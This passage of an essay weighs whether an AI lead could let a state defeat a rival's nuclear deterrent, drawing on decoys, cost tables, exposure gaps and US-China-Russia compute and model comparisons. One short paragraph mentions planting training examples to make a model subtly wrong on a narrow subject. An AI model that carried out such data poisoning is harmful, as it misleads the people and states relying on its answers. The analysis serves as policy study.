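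Decoys in space could follow the same course. They are light, so they use little of a missile's payload. Pimpale proposes hitting each object with a laser pulse strong enough to vaporise a little of its surface, which would nudge a light decoy off its path but barely move a heavy warhead. The defender could respond with heavier decoys, but these would leave less payload for warheads.

Neither sequence has to end there. A defender could park old diesel trucks with their engines running under empty stretches of netting, so that satellites that detect exhaust would find it there too. Pimpale expects the defender's third move to be expensive, but this one would be cheap. He and Winter-Levy disagree about whether the defender will have another cheap countermeasure once the attacker has defeated one.

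Suppose defeating any one countermeasure costs the attacker $20 billion with equal AI, and its lead cuts that tenfold to $2 billion. The defender's first countermeasure costs $0.5 billion. The table shows what happens if later ones cost the same, and if each costs three times as much as the last. (All figures are invented, in billions of dollars.)

| Round | Defender, steady cost | Defender, rising cost | Attacker, equal AI | Attacker, large lead |
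|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 20 | 2 |

If both sides have equally good AI, the defender pays less than the attacker in all four rounds, whether its costs stay steady or rise. If the attacker has much better AI, the defender still pays a quarter as much as the attacker in every round as long as its costs stay steady. If its costs rise, it pays more than the attacker in the third round.

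The attacker may be able to afford an unfavourable ratio. After a tenfold fall in the attacker's costs, the defender can keep going only if

attacker's old cost / (10 × defender's cost) > attacker's budget / defender's budget

In the steady case the left side is 4, so the defender can hold out against an attacker with three times its budget but not against one with five times. To hold out against an attacker with 15 times its budget, the defender would need countermeasures that used to cost 150 times as much to defeat as to build.

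Over several rounds, speed matters as well as cost. Suppose the defender fields each new countermeasure six months after the attacker defeats the last, and the attacker then needs three years to defeat the new one. The defender is exposed for six months in every three and a half years, or 14 per cent of the time. If better AI lets the attacker defeat each countermeasure in one year, the share rises to 33 per cent, even if the defender is still paying less. But an attacker that needs a new satellite constellation each time would struggle to finish in a year, because manufacturing and launch capacity would limit its speed. Pimpale names mass production as the largest technical doubt about his plan, since much of the necessary know-how is in workers' heads.

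Some countermeasures are much more exposed to an AI lead than others. An attacker has to deal with extra missiles, silos and hiding places more or less one by one. But if the attacker writes a program that recognises a decoy, all identical decoys can fail at once. Decoys are low-tech, but a defender with poor AI may not find out that they have stopped working.

### Buying time, and having a use for it

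The LessWrong post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between these two. It argues that a disarming strike on its own is unlikely, because decoys and camouflage are cheap and the attacker could never be sure enough of success. That uncertainty gives the defender time. A state with its own AI can use the time to develop new countermeasures, which create more uncertainty and give it more time. A state without AI can't use the time this way, so the state leading in AI eventually wears it down.

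The leader might not need to destroy the laggard's weapons to win, so the laggard could lose even with no exposure gap. The post describes a state that uses its wealth and conventional forces to extract a series of small concessions, none worth fighting a nuclear war over, until its rival collapses politically as the Soviet Union did.

Winter-Levy gives a good counterexample, North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output, and they still can't make it give way on matters it cares about. The Soviet Union also had many troubles besides the arms race. The post's claim that time is useless without AI also seems too strong, since a state can use the time to dig tunnels and build missiles with the methods it already has. The claim is more convincing for decoys and computer networks, where the defender needs good AI to find its own weaknesses.

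### Who would have what

A state can lead in AI models, computing power or manufacturing without leading in the other two. Better models can do harder engineering, and more computing power lets more copies of a model work at once. Factories turn the resulting designs into weapons and countermeasures.

American AI models are months ahead of Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap can look smaller at times. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, came third on an independent index.

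A seven-month lag is short compared with the time it takes to build weapons. In the exposure-gap table, the defender is exposed for 0.4 years when both sides design ten times faster. If the defender had to wait seven months for an equally good model before it could start designing, the gap would grow to about one year.

The lag matters more if AI improves quickly. If AI doubles an engineer's output every year, a seven-month lead makes the leader's engineers about 1.5 times as productive as the laggard's. For the same lead to make them ten times as productive, output would have to double roughly every two months. The costs of a rival seven months behind would also fall, so Pimpale's second step needs either very fast progress or a much longer lag than China has had. He does expect a lead to widen once AI does much of the work of improving AI.

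The published comparisons also leave out any model that a company has not released publicly. If the strongest American models went only to the American government and a few partners, the lag that mattered for weapons could be longer than seven months.

The American lead in computing is much larger. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the biggest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, and will have the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind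 Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. They attribute the gap to American export controls, which they think will probably keep Huawei from catching up.

China makes up some of the difference by renting computing power in foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, puts this remote use at the equivalent of a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. But a weapons laboratory would be unwise to send secret designs to a computer in another country, where the owner might read them or cut off access in a crisis, so the chips in China probably matter most for military work.

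A defender may not need many AI chips. When Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method, it gave each one 3,000 hours of specialised chip time. If the chips are comparable, 1 per cent of Horinger could supply that in under four hours. A Chinese decoy programme would probably run short of test ranges before it ran short of chips. An attacker searching decades of sonar recordings and satellite images for every launcher and submarine would need far more computing than the decoy programme, so a chip shortage would hurt the attacker more.

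China's industrial capacity could give it an advantage. Pimpale considers it stronger than America's and thinks slow AI progress would therefore help China. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's rapid expansion of electricity supply could also help it narrow the gap in AI. The United States has an advantage in what a disarming strike would need, since SpaceX alone has roughly 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, though Pimpale's constellation would be ten times larger. China already has the construction crews and ordinary factories it needs for silos, tunnels and decoys. The LessWrong post concludes that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent even if it won the AI race, and the evidence on factories makes that more likely.

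Russia is harder to judge. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts its ability to compete in AI at approximately zero. Pimpale expects Russia's military to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and thinks these will be several years behind the frontier. The current gap is much smaller. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, and by six or seven months in cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would still put the average at under eight months.

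Russia would still need chips to run such a model, and it would have to trust whoever trained it. Pimpale describes how somebody could plant training examples that make a model subtly wrong about one narrow subject, such as laser design. He has saboteurs in mind, but a supplier could do this more easily. Russia could also lose access to the best Chinese models if the companies that make them stopped publishing them. But its large and varied arsenal gives it more time than any other lagging country would have.

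The smaller nuclear powers have less time and fewer ways to use it. Missile defences that would fail against Russia might stop the few missiles that survived a strike on North Korea or Pakistan. Britain relies entirely on submarines, so one breakthrough in detection could expose its whole force. Alliances help some of the smaller powers. Pimpale points out that NATO's mutual defence commitment might force a state attacking the United States to disarm Britain and France as well. Those two could presumably also use American AI.

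A small state without such an ally can at least use open-weight models to look for flaws in its own command network. Epoch AI found that one of them, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Any nuclear state can afford that, but so can its enemies, and they will try to attack any network it is slow to repair in the same way.
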